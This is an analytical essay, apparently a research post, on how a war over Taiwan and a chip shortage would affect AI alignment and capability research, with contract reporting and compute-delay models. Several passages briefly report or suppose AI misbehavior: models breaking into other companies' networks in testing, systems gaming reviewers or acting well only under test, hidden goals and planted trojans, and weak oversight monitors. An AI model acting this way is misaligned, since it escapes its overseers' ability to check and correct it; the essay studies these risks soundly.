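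Funding and priorities changed more. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's science funding drops below 1% of GDP, falling behind globally* reports that state spending on civilian science fell from 0.47 percent of GDP in 2021 to 0.36 percent in 2024. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, which has an interest in showing Russian decline, and the share may have fallen partly because the economy grew. But the drop is consistent with The Star's *Russian scientists can't decide whether to flee or adapt as war rages* (2023), which reported that the government was awarding more scholarships for weapons-related research. Russia also opened treason cases against scientists, which made foreign contacts dangerous.

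Even so, scientific contact didn't collapse as it had in 1914. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) compares the number of joint papers with what would be expected from each country's output. Large international collaborations between Russia and EU countries became less intense, but in 2024 they were still above the expected level. For the 13 countries that joined the EU from 2004 onward, collaboration was about 2.5 times that level. American and Chinese AI researchers might therefore keep some contact during a war over Taiwan, although Russia and the EU were not fighting directly.

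### Safety work on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most useful precedent for safety research in wartime, because their builders knew from the start that the technology was dangerous. Some of the safety work came before the first bomb and some came many years later.

Radiation protection predated the first nuclear reactor. In 1934 an American advisory committee recommended a daily limit on X-ray exposure. In the summer of 1942 the Chicago laboratory building the reactor set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone, several months before the reactor ran. Its staff measured workers' exposure, designed shielding and founded the profession now known as health physics. In early 1944, when only tiny amounts of plutonium existed, the chemist Glenn Seaborg urged Stone to study its dangers, and researchers at Berkeley soon began testing plutonium on animals.

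The project's leaders had a practical reason to pay for this, since sick workers would have slowed production and might have drawn attention to a secret program. People outside the factories got less protection. The army didn't warn families who lived near the site of the first bomb test in July 1945. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected 18 patients with plutonium, almost all without informed consent, to learn how to estimate how much a worker had absorbed.

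Before the first nuclear test, physicists also checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Hans Bethe's calculations soon suggested that it couldn't, and the project continued. Teller and two colleagues issued a fuller report in August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan.

Work on the safety of the bombs came much later. The naval officer William Parsons loaded the explosive charge into the Hiroshima bomb during the flight because he feared that a crash on takeoff could set the bomb off. At Los Alamos, scientists ran experiments in which they brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction by hand. The laboratory stopped these experiments only after two of the scientists had died, one in 1945 and one in 1946.

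In June 1962, almost 17 years after Hiroshima, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks, known as permissive action links, prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorization. Members of Congress had visited NATO bases and worried about how lightly guarded some of the weapons were. In March 1968, less than two months after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, the Pentagon required the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be below one in a million.

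Researchers dealt early with dangers that could stop the project, but put off safety work if the weapon could function without it. Some alignment research would probably get similar early priority in a war, because a military wouldn't want an AI agent that ignored its orders. Research on dangers that might appear only in much stronger systems would be harder to justify to a general who needed results that month. The calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a partial exception, but it needed only a few physicists for a short time, and its result allowed the work to continue.

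### How AI differs

OSRD and the Cold War military could redirect American science because university researchers had few other sources of large grants. AI companies get plenty of money from investors and customers. The Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems would be enough to rent less than 2 percent of American AI chips for a year, and even ten times that sum wouldn't give the Pentagon a position in AI close to the one it held in physics in 1954.

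The wartime drug companies resemble frontier labs more than the physicists do. They paid for most of their own work on penicillin, and their future customers were mostly civilians. Other firms refused OSRD's contracts until it improved the terms. AI companies could bargain similarly, and they would have the most reason to cooperate on systems they could also sell to civilians. But private money doesn't necessarily protect alignment research, since customers mainly pay for what a model can do.

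University and nonprofit safety researchers look more like the physicists. Many depend on grants and borrowed compute, and in a long shortage a government with priority rights might be the only donor with chips. That could give it a lot of influence over their research but little over the labs. The labs would also lose some independence if a wartime recession drove away their investors and left the government as their largest customer.

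## Whether wartime AI research would be directed to military use

Military budgets are currently too small to buy control of the frontier labs, but governments can influence what AI researchers work on in other ways. They can write conditions into contracts, classify results, deny security clearances, borrow staff and decide who may use scarce compute. The US government already does most of this in peacetime, on a small scale.

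### Contracts with frontier labs

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. According to the article, the labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon can give them test data for military tasks and briefings on threats, which it hopes will help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military problems could therefore affect what a lab improves next, even if the Pentagon doesn't tell its researchers what to study.

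The effect is probably small so far. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), so it brings in at most about $100 million a year. That is enough to rent roughly 4,000 H100s for the year at October's price.

The military is also still catching up with ordinary customers in its access to AI. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users of its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. A military in that position needs better access to existing models more than it needs new research. That could change after a few months of war, if commanders ran into problems that commercial models couldn't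 solve.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to run their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute over how the military could use Claude. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the military to replace a lab that asks for safety conditions.

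President Trump made such conditions riskier for the labs in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. A lab that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would need permission to withdraw or retrain it. During a battle, a commander who relied on that model would have good reason to refuse.

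### Secrecy, clearances and staff

Scientists can't publish classified work in a journal, and outside researchers can't check it. Even the contracts are partly secret. OpenAI amended its agreement in February 2026, and the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the new version before releasing it to The Intercept, so outsiders can't tell what checks the two sides agreed on. Secrecy could also slow alignment research at other labs, because a researcher who discovered a new kind of failure in a classified system might be unable to warn people running similar models elsewhere.

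Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, a serious limit in a field with so many immigrants. An older study by CSET found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, most often in China. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 of the researchers it first named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These figures overstate how many people would be excluded, since many immigrants have become citizens. But in a war with China, officials would probably take longer to clear Chinese-born citizens and reject more of them.

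A clearance rule only keeps people off classified projects. Foreign researchers at a lab could still do unclassified work, and some might move to alignment because military projects were closed to them. An export rule could block their unclassified work too. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to release two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. If the government applied such a rule strictly in wartime, foreign employees couldn't study their own company's best models. The article describes the administration's signals to these employees as mixed, so it's unclear how much officials want to restrict them.

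The government can also borrow people from outside. OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with security problems when needed. The Second World War radar program took thousands of scientists away from other work, but a much smaller transfer could hurt alignment research. The field has few experienced people, and a military would want those who know how to test models for dangerous behavior to check its own systems.

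Attaching conditions to compute is the least developed of these methods. Trump's memorandum calls for a plan to give security agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. Whoever ran those facilities could choose which research to allow there. No known rule requires a lab to do military research in return for chips. In a war, though, a rated contract could help a lab keep its rented compute, so some labs might seek military work for that reason alone.

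A new federal body might coordinate all this. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Its members include Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and is responsible for the expert reserve, and Michael. Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI, but he didn't announce a budget or any power to assign research. In a war, agencies could still use it to argue over researchers and chips.

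### The prediction that alignment would lose

People who expect a war to harm alignment research argue that a military wants results before the enemy has them and wants to keep them secret. Under that pressure, a lab might move its safety staff to military projects, stop publishing and shut out reviewers, without anyone deciding to abandon alignment.

Some of the Pentagon's peacetime behavior fits this prediction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that responsible AI, for his department, means AI that understands its mission is warfighting, not advancing an ideology, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four labs' models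 before awarding the 2025 contracts, officials didn't fully answer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that there has been minimal transparency about military AI while companies gain influence over the testing of their own products.

The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. Biddle found the phrase in a contract document that the government released as final. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the document was an early draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but later withdrew the confirmation.

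All this is good evidence that the Pentagon is in a hurry and keeps a lot secret, but weaker evidence about alignment research, which the labs still pay for themselves. The June memorandum may also have changed less than its tone suggests. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from President Biden's policy.

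### The prediction that militaries would pay for alignment

Hardly anyone seems to have argued at length that militaries would fund alignment research, but the reasoning is simple. Militaries can't rely on a system that might ignore orders or fail without warning, and the risk grows as AI agents do more on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. In a war with China, an agent that did this might attack a nuclear command system that its own side had deliberately avoided attacking. On this view, militaries would want reliable, controllable AI at least as much as civilian customers do, and would pay for the research.

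Official policy partly supports this. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to give priority to research on four properties:

- reliability, meaning that a system performs as required under given conditions
- robustness, meaning that it keeps working in varied circumstances, including ones its designers didn't plan for
- steerability, the ability to shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives
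- controllability, the ability to monitor it and take corrective action

Steerability is close to the usual meaning of alignment. If agencies took the definition literally, they could fund much of the work alignment researchers already do. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range.

But the White House budgeted no money for this and made part of it depend on funding from Congress. The former intelligence official Vinh Nguyen, writing alongside Horowitz, notes that the policy moves testing inside the security agencies. Under Biden, a civilian standards body had arranged voluntary tests of frontier models. Military testers could examine systems closed to outsiders, but other researchers might never learn the results. Horowitz doubts that the administration will keep the memorandum's promises on accountability.

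The 2025 contracts come somewhat closer to addressing frontier risks, because they require the labs to forecast dangers from their next models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress speculative risks that suit the companies. She would rely on independent assessments instead. Forecasting dangers costs much less than the research needed to prevent them.

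A proposal in Congress shows where defense money for more advanced AI might go. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have the Pentagon create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI means for national security, analyze competition with China and other adversaries, and develop countermeasures against enemy AI. The first task might include keeping America's own AGI under control, but the amendment doesn't mention it.

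### What military assurance programs have paid for

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on trustworthy AI for about a decade. In 2018 it announced more than $2 billion for AI over several years, only part of it for research on reliability and security. A single DARPA program typically costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts about four years. That is a large sum for a university group, but very small compared with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in 2026.

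DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to build systems that could give reasons their users understood. Users generally liked the explanations, but performed better with them only on some tasks, mainly harder ones. Another program, Assured Autonomy, looked for ways to guarantee the safety of machines that learn. In one demonstration, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft while separate monitors checked whether it was still safe. The combined system stayed safe even when the network had defects.

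A third program, GARD, studied inputs designed to fool AI, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a road sign. It produced free testing tools, but nobody has found a general defense. These programs have produced useful methods and some partial failures, which is a reasonable record for research agencies. They also published much of their work, so military sponsors don't always insist on secrecy. But DARPA ran them in peacetime, and it could restrict publication during a war.

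### Obeying an operator and staying safe

Making a system follow its operator's instructions is a different problem from making it safe once it is more capable than the people supervising it. In the taxiing demonstration, engineers knew that correct behavior meant staying near the center line, so a monitor could measure the aircraft's distance from the line and stop it if it strayed.

Suppose an AI system plans a cyber operation with 50,000 steps, and no officer can check them all before the attack. The system might have learned to produce plans that look good to reviewers, or to behave well only when it detects signs of a test. It could follow every order for months and still pursue a goal its commanders didn't want once it had the chance. Controllability as the White House defines it would help only if the people watching could recognize that something was wrong. Researchers would need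 ways for weaker supervisors to check stronger systems, and tools for finding a model's hidden goals.

Nearly all the military assurance work described above is about making systems follow their operator, but there is some overlap with alignment research. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, began a program called TrojAI to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker has planted in a model. A method that finds trojans might also help find harmful tendencies that arose in training. However, researchers can copy an attacker's trojan, including its trigger and purpose, in experiments, and nobody knows whether a goal that a very capable model was hiding would look similar.

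Militaries would therefore probably fund alignment research that makes AI systems reliable and obedient, but the case that they would fund research on systems that become more capable than their supervisors is much weaker. Success at the easier problem could make the harder one worse, because a model that passed its reliability tests would get more authority sooner. A wartime government would also have little patience for researchers who said the tests missed the main danger.

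### Whether military money could replace lost chips

More money couldn't quickly replace the lost chip production. If the world's stock of AI chips would have grown from 40 million to 100 million H100-equivalents in a year without a war, renting the missing 60 million at October's price would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than the US defense budget. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes American and Chinese domestic production together would be about 10 percent or less of the former world market. If so, factories could supply at most about 6 million of the missing chips. Government money could help pay for new factories and more efficient algorithms, but the factories would take years to build.

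*Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, also asks whether the damage to chip supply or the boost from military research would be larger. In December 2025 it gave an 18 percent chance that a war would make AGI arrive sooner. This figure only illustrates what a few interested people thought. The market cancels all bets if there is no war, and if there is one, nobody will be able to see when AGI would have arrived without it. The market also doesn't cover whether alignment research would benefit.

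Alignment research starts from a much smaller base, so money could make more difference there. At October's price, $1 billion would rent about 42,000 H100s for a year, roughly fifty times the number of H100s and H200s at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Even if rents quadrupled, it would rent more than 10,000. The Pentagon requested more than ten times that sum for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, so it could afford to replace the compute that many outside safety groups would lose. To do so, it would have to choose to support the research, and either outbid other users for existing chips or use its priority rights to get them.

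## How much a halt in chip deliveries would slow capability research

If military money couldn't replace the missing chips, AI companies would have to work with the ones they had. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, twelve months without deliveries would leave them with 40 percent of the compute they would otherwise have, and two years with 16 percent. Capability research would slow but not stop, because companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out.

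The effect of a halt in chip deliveries on capability research would depend on how labs use new chips. Only a small part of their research compute goes into the training runs that produce finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on the final runs for released models. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 and 23 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A shortage would therefore mainly reduce how much labs could experiment.

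### Research speed, labor and compute

Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and chips run the tests. Economists describe this kind of process with a production function, a formula that relates the amount of output to the inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research:

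speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. It depends on labor, which includes research by people and AI agents, and on compute, the chips that run experiments. If a lab loses half its experiment compute but keeps all its labor, its pace falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its previous level. The exponent 0.45 is the elasticity of research pace with respect to compute, which measures how strongly pace responds to compute. If the lab loses half of both inputs, its pace also halves, because the exponents for labor and compute add up to one.

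If labor grew as planned during a halt, software research after one year would have 40 percent of the expected compute and run at 66 percent of the speed it would have had without the halt. It would run at 44 percent after two years and 29 percent after three.

Those figures are too high if AI agents do much of the research, because the agents need chips too. If labor depended entirely on compute, a lab with 40 percent of the expected chips would work at 40 percent of the expected speed. The real figure after a year should be between 40 and 66 percent, because human researchers still matter and a lab can get more work out of the same chips as its models become more efficient.

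Greenblatt's formula also treats labor and compute as fairly easy to swap, so a lab with enough extra labor could make up for any loss of chips. That is doubtful if some ideas need a large experiment, however clever the researcher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect AI systems that improve their own algorithms to make several years of progress in one. Others expect a shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, to prevent this.

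### What drove the recent acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on labor and compute comes from one company. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

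The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

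METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

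Tadepalli disputes that a lab could do well without new chips, even though these findings attribute most of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so the lab has a strong incentive to triple their compute for experiments. If it does, research speed triples under Greenblatt's formula, with labor responsible for 55 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent the same way attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute.

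Tadepalli's claim is about compute for experiments, so it can be true even if METR is right about training compute. But Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do. If extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive, the company would have added fewer of them, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Reports cited by Epoch AI give Tadepalli some support. They say Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, though some of that paid for serving customers.

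Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. If only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because later improvements are also harder to find, Cotra guesses that the figure today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

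By Cotra's numbers, a roughly tenfold increase in research labor only doubled the pace of progress. More labor is therefore a poor substitute for chips, though it might still offset a short halt. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab with 40 percent of its expected experiment compute would need about 2.1 times its expected labor to keep up, which doesn't seem impossible after a tenfold increase. But the extra labor would come from AI agents, which would have to run on the same chips as the experiments.

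Cotra's reasoning also helps separate the direct effect of a halt from the indirect one. Suppose software normally supplies half of progress and now improves three times as fast, while training compute grows as before. Total progress doubles, and software supplies three quarters of it. If training compute then stopped growing, the direct effect would be to slow progress by only a quarter. Most of the slowdown would come later and indirectly, as researchers ran short of compute for experiments and agents.

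These estimates are uncertain because good forecasters have recently misjudged how much AI speeds up research. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its staff work as if they were four times faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration, but that finding is about a company that could still buy chips.

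### A worked example of a halt

To get from research speed to a delay in months requires a model of the whole path. The economist Li Gan published a suitable one in November 2026, although it addresses a different problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a lab should take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from its capability research. The model follows one lab from the point where AI can take over its coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts. With normal growth in compute, this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project. The central equation is

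pace = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *F* is the lab's capability, which goes from 0 to 1. *K* is its installed compute, which starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and *x* is the share of that compute used for capability research. The elasticity ε is 0.5. The term φ(*F*) is how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability *F*. It rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1, because better models do research faster.

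With ε at 0.5, research capacity, (*xK*)^ε, doubles every twelve months if compute doubles every six. Gan shows that a lab that halves the share of compute it gives to capability research finishes 4.1 months late with this growth and 7.5 months late without it. The delay is shorter with growth because the slowed lab has more chips by the time it works toward the later levels of capability.

Gan doesn't consider a halt in deliveries, but the equation gives an answer if *K* stays at 1. Dividing both sides by φ(*F*) shows that the lab needs a fixed total amount of research capacity to reach the endpoint, however long that takes. Count one month of research at the starting level of compute as one unit. With normal growth, a month of research at time *t* is worth 2^(*t*/12) units. Over 18 months these add up to

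(12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) = 31.7 units

With no new chips, each month counts as exactly one unit, so the lab needs 31.7 months and finishes about 14 months late. The delay is the same however strongly better models speed up research, as long as the normal path takes 18 months.

Other cases follow from the same equation. If the lab also loses half its compute at the start, the same progress takes √2 times as long. If it raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent of its compute, it makes √1.5 times as much progress each month. If deliveries stop partway through, its compute stays at the level it has reached by then.

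| What happens | Months to the endpoint | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps doubling every six months | 18 | 0 |
| Deliveries stop at the start | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Deliveries stop at the start and the lab loses half its compute | 44.8 | 26.8 |
| Deliveries stop at the start and capability research gets 75 percent of compute | 25.8 | 7.8 |
| Deliveries stop after six months | 23.3 | 5.3 |
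| Deliveries stop after twelve months | 19.2 | 1.2 |

The delay to capability research depends more on when the war starts than on anything the lab does. A halt in chip deliveries that begins a year into the final stretch delays it by barely a month, because the lab already has four times its starting compute and AI is doing much of the research. A shortage would have to come early to cause much delay.

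Doubling every six months matches the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending, but world chip deliveries have been doubling about every nine months. With nine-month doubling and Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.45, research capacity doubles every 20 months (9 ÷ 0.45). The total is then (20 / ln 2) × (2^0.9 − 1) = 25 units, and the delay falls to seven months. Agents that compete with experiments for chips lengthen the delay, because they make research depend more on compute. As the elasticity ε approaches 1, still with nine-month doubling, the time the lab needs approaches 39 months and the delay approaches 21.

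If powerful systems are further off, the delay grows more than proportionally, because most of the research on a long path happens near the end, on chips not yet made. With compute doubling every nine months and an elasticity of 0.45, a path that would normally take four years would take more than ten on frozen compute.

Gan built the model for a different purpose. It takes the growth of compute as given and limits capability research to at most half of compute, so the 75 percent case goes beyond the paper's own limits. It also assumes that a lab can reach any level of capability with any amount of compute, given enough time. Compute would normally grow eightfold over the 18 months, and if the last step requires a training run that uses all of it, research on the old chips might never get there. The model also assumes that chips don't wear out, and nobody has measured the elasticity well.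 The delays of seven to 21 months from an early halt indicate the rough scale, but a different starting assumption could easily move them outside that range.

### Where labs could find more compute

A lab that needed chips for research could reassign those it uses to serve customers. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, so the chips would be easy to reassign. But there may not be many of them, since Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers get at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If Anthropic stopped serving them all, its other work would have 1.4 to 1.6 times as much compute, a gain equal to four to six months of growth in the world's compute at its usual rate. Under Greenblatt's formula, software research would speed up by 15 to 24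 percent.

It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would still have to pay the cloud companies every month. Investors might cover the bill for a while if they expected the winner of the race to earn it back, but they would have to believe that during a war and probably a recession.

Labs could also shift compute from experiments to training. If a lab started with OpenAI's 2024 proportions, raising the share of research compute used for final training runs from 10 to 50 percent would increase final training compute fivefold, equivalent to about 21 months of normal growth. The share for experiments and other research would fall from 90 to 50 percent, which would slow software progress by 23 percent according to Greenblatt's formula. This shift looks attractive for a lab that wants an impressive model soon, but the lab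 would have to rely on ideas it had already tested, and it might not have a single cluster big enough for the run.

Other companies own a lot of chips that a frontier lab could rent or buy. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and image and video generators, among other things. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

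Such deals could keep one lab growing through a long shortage, but not all of them. If the five developers started with half of the world's compute and acquired the other half, their compute would double, which is nine months of normal growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the industry's, perhaps fourfold a year. At that rate, even acquiring the entire world stock would sustain their growth for little more than a year. Their share has probably risen since then, which leaves them less to acquire, and Chinese owners would be unlikely to rent chips to American labs during a war.

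### Better algorithms on the same chips

If labs couldn't buy new chips, they would put more effort into getting more out of the ones they had. It is very hard to predict how much progress they would make this way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. Labs could keep improving their data during a shortage, though making synthetic data also requires chips.

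Some algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew. Such techniques would help little during a halt, because nobody could build the larger models that make them worthwhile. If they account for much of past software progress, a halt would slow further software progress more than Greenblatt's formula implies.

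Chinese companies show that a lab can build good models with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But companies behind the leaders can skip many experiments because they can see what worked for someone else, so their success doesn't show that a shortage would prompt enough invention to make up for the missing chips. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax also spends a larger part of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, which fits a company that needs fewer experiments, though Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern. In a shortage, the leading labs couldn't save compute this way because they have nobody ahead of them to copy, and the companies behind them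 would have less to copy as the leaders slowed.

### What happens when chips return

Some of the delay might disappear after the war because of an overhang. Labs might by then have better algorithms, new chip designs and finished but empty data centers, so capabilities could jump once factories recovered. Nobody seems to have worked this argument out for a war over Taiwan, but Gan's equation gives a sense of how much the overhang could matter.

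Suppose deliveries stop for the first three years of the same four-year path, again with nine-month doubling and an elasticity of 0.45. When they resume, the lab has made as much progress as it would normally have made in 23 months, so it is 13 months behind. If the stock of chips immediately rises to the level it would have reached without the war, research speeds up 3.5-fold and the lab reaches the endpoint only six months late. If the stock instead starts growing again from its old level at its old rate, the lab stays three years behind in compute and reaches the endpoint 28 months late.

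Multi-query attention is decent evidence that an overhang can exist, since the idea was known for years before models were large enough to benefit from it. A long shortage could produce several more like it, but labs would have trouble recognising them. An idea that helps only large models looks mediocre in small tests, so when chips came back, researchers would first have to find out which of their untried ideas worked. Labs would immediately use any ideas that help at small scale on the chips they had, and that progress is already included in the slower wartime pace.

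The number of chips needed is a bigger problem for the argument. After three years without deliveries, a return to the old trend would require new chips with about 15 times the computing power of the existing stock. That stock is roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so the gap would be about 600 million, or about 25 times what the industry delivered in the past year. Chipmakers could not close it quickly, especially if they had just finished rebuilding their factories. After a war that destroyed the fabs, something close to the 28-month case is much more likely than the six-month one, and growth might well resume at a slower rate than before.

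If a blockade lasted only a few months, labs might recover most of the lost progress within a year, because finished chips would be waiting in Taiwan and buyers would have had time to prepare buildings and power for them. During that catch-up, safety researchers would have less time than usual to examine each new model before a stronger one replaced it.

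## How much compute alignment research needs

A chip shortage would favor alignment only if it slowed alignment research less than it slowed capabilities research. Some alignment work takes one person and a few chips, while monitoring an AI system can add a fifth to the compute that system uses. Several kinds of alignment work depend more on access to a strong model than on the number of chips.

### From theory to monitoring

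Theorists used to need almost no compute, but some now use a lot of it. In 2026 the safety startup Resolution wanted a computer-checkable proof of a theorem that it uses to study how AI models generalize from their training data. A researcher worked out a plan with AI agents, which carried it out in about a week and produced 600,000 lines of code. The agents used an estimated $135,000 worth of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*. At October's rental price, that would rent nearly 300 H100s for the week. Resolution needed access to a model that could do the mathematics more than it needed its own chips. A theorist who lost that access could still work by hand, but more slowly.

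Experiments on small open models are cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that anyone can download, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200. Training for all 1,601 methods they proposed adds up to about 800 hours, which would cost roughly $2,200 at the H100 price. A university group with four H200s could do that much training in under nine days. Neither chips nor access to a frontier model would limit this work in a shortage.

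Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but normally only a frontier lab's own staff can examine the weights of its best models. Some interpretability techniques need very little compute on small models. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents edited the internal pattern associated with refusal so that models would resist harmful requests, within the same 30-minute limit. In a shortage, outsiders could continue this work on open models, but extra chips wouldn't give them access to a closed model's weights.

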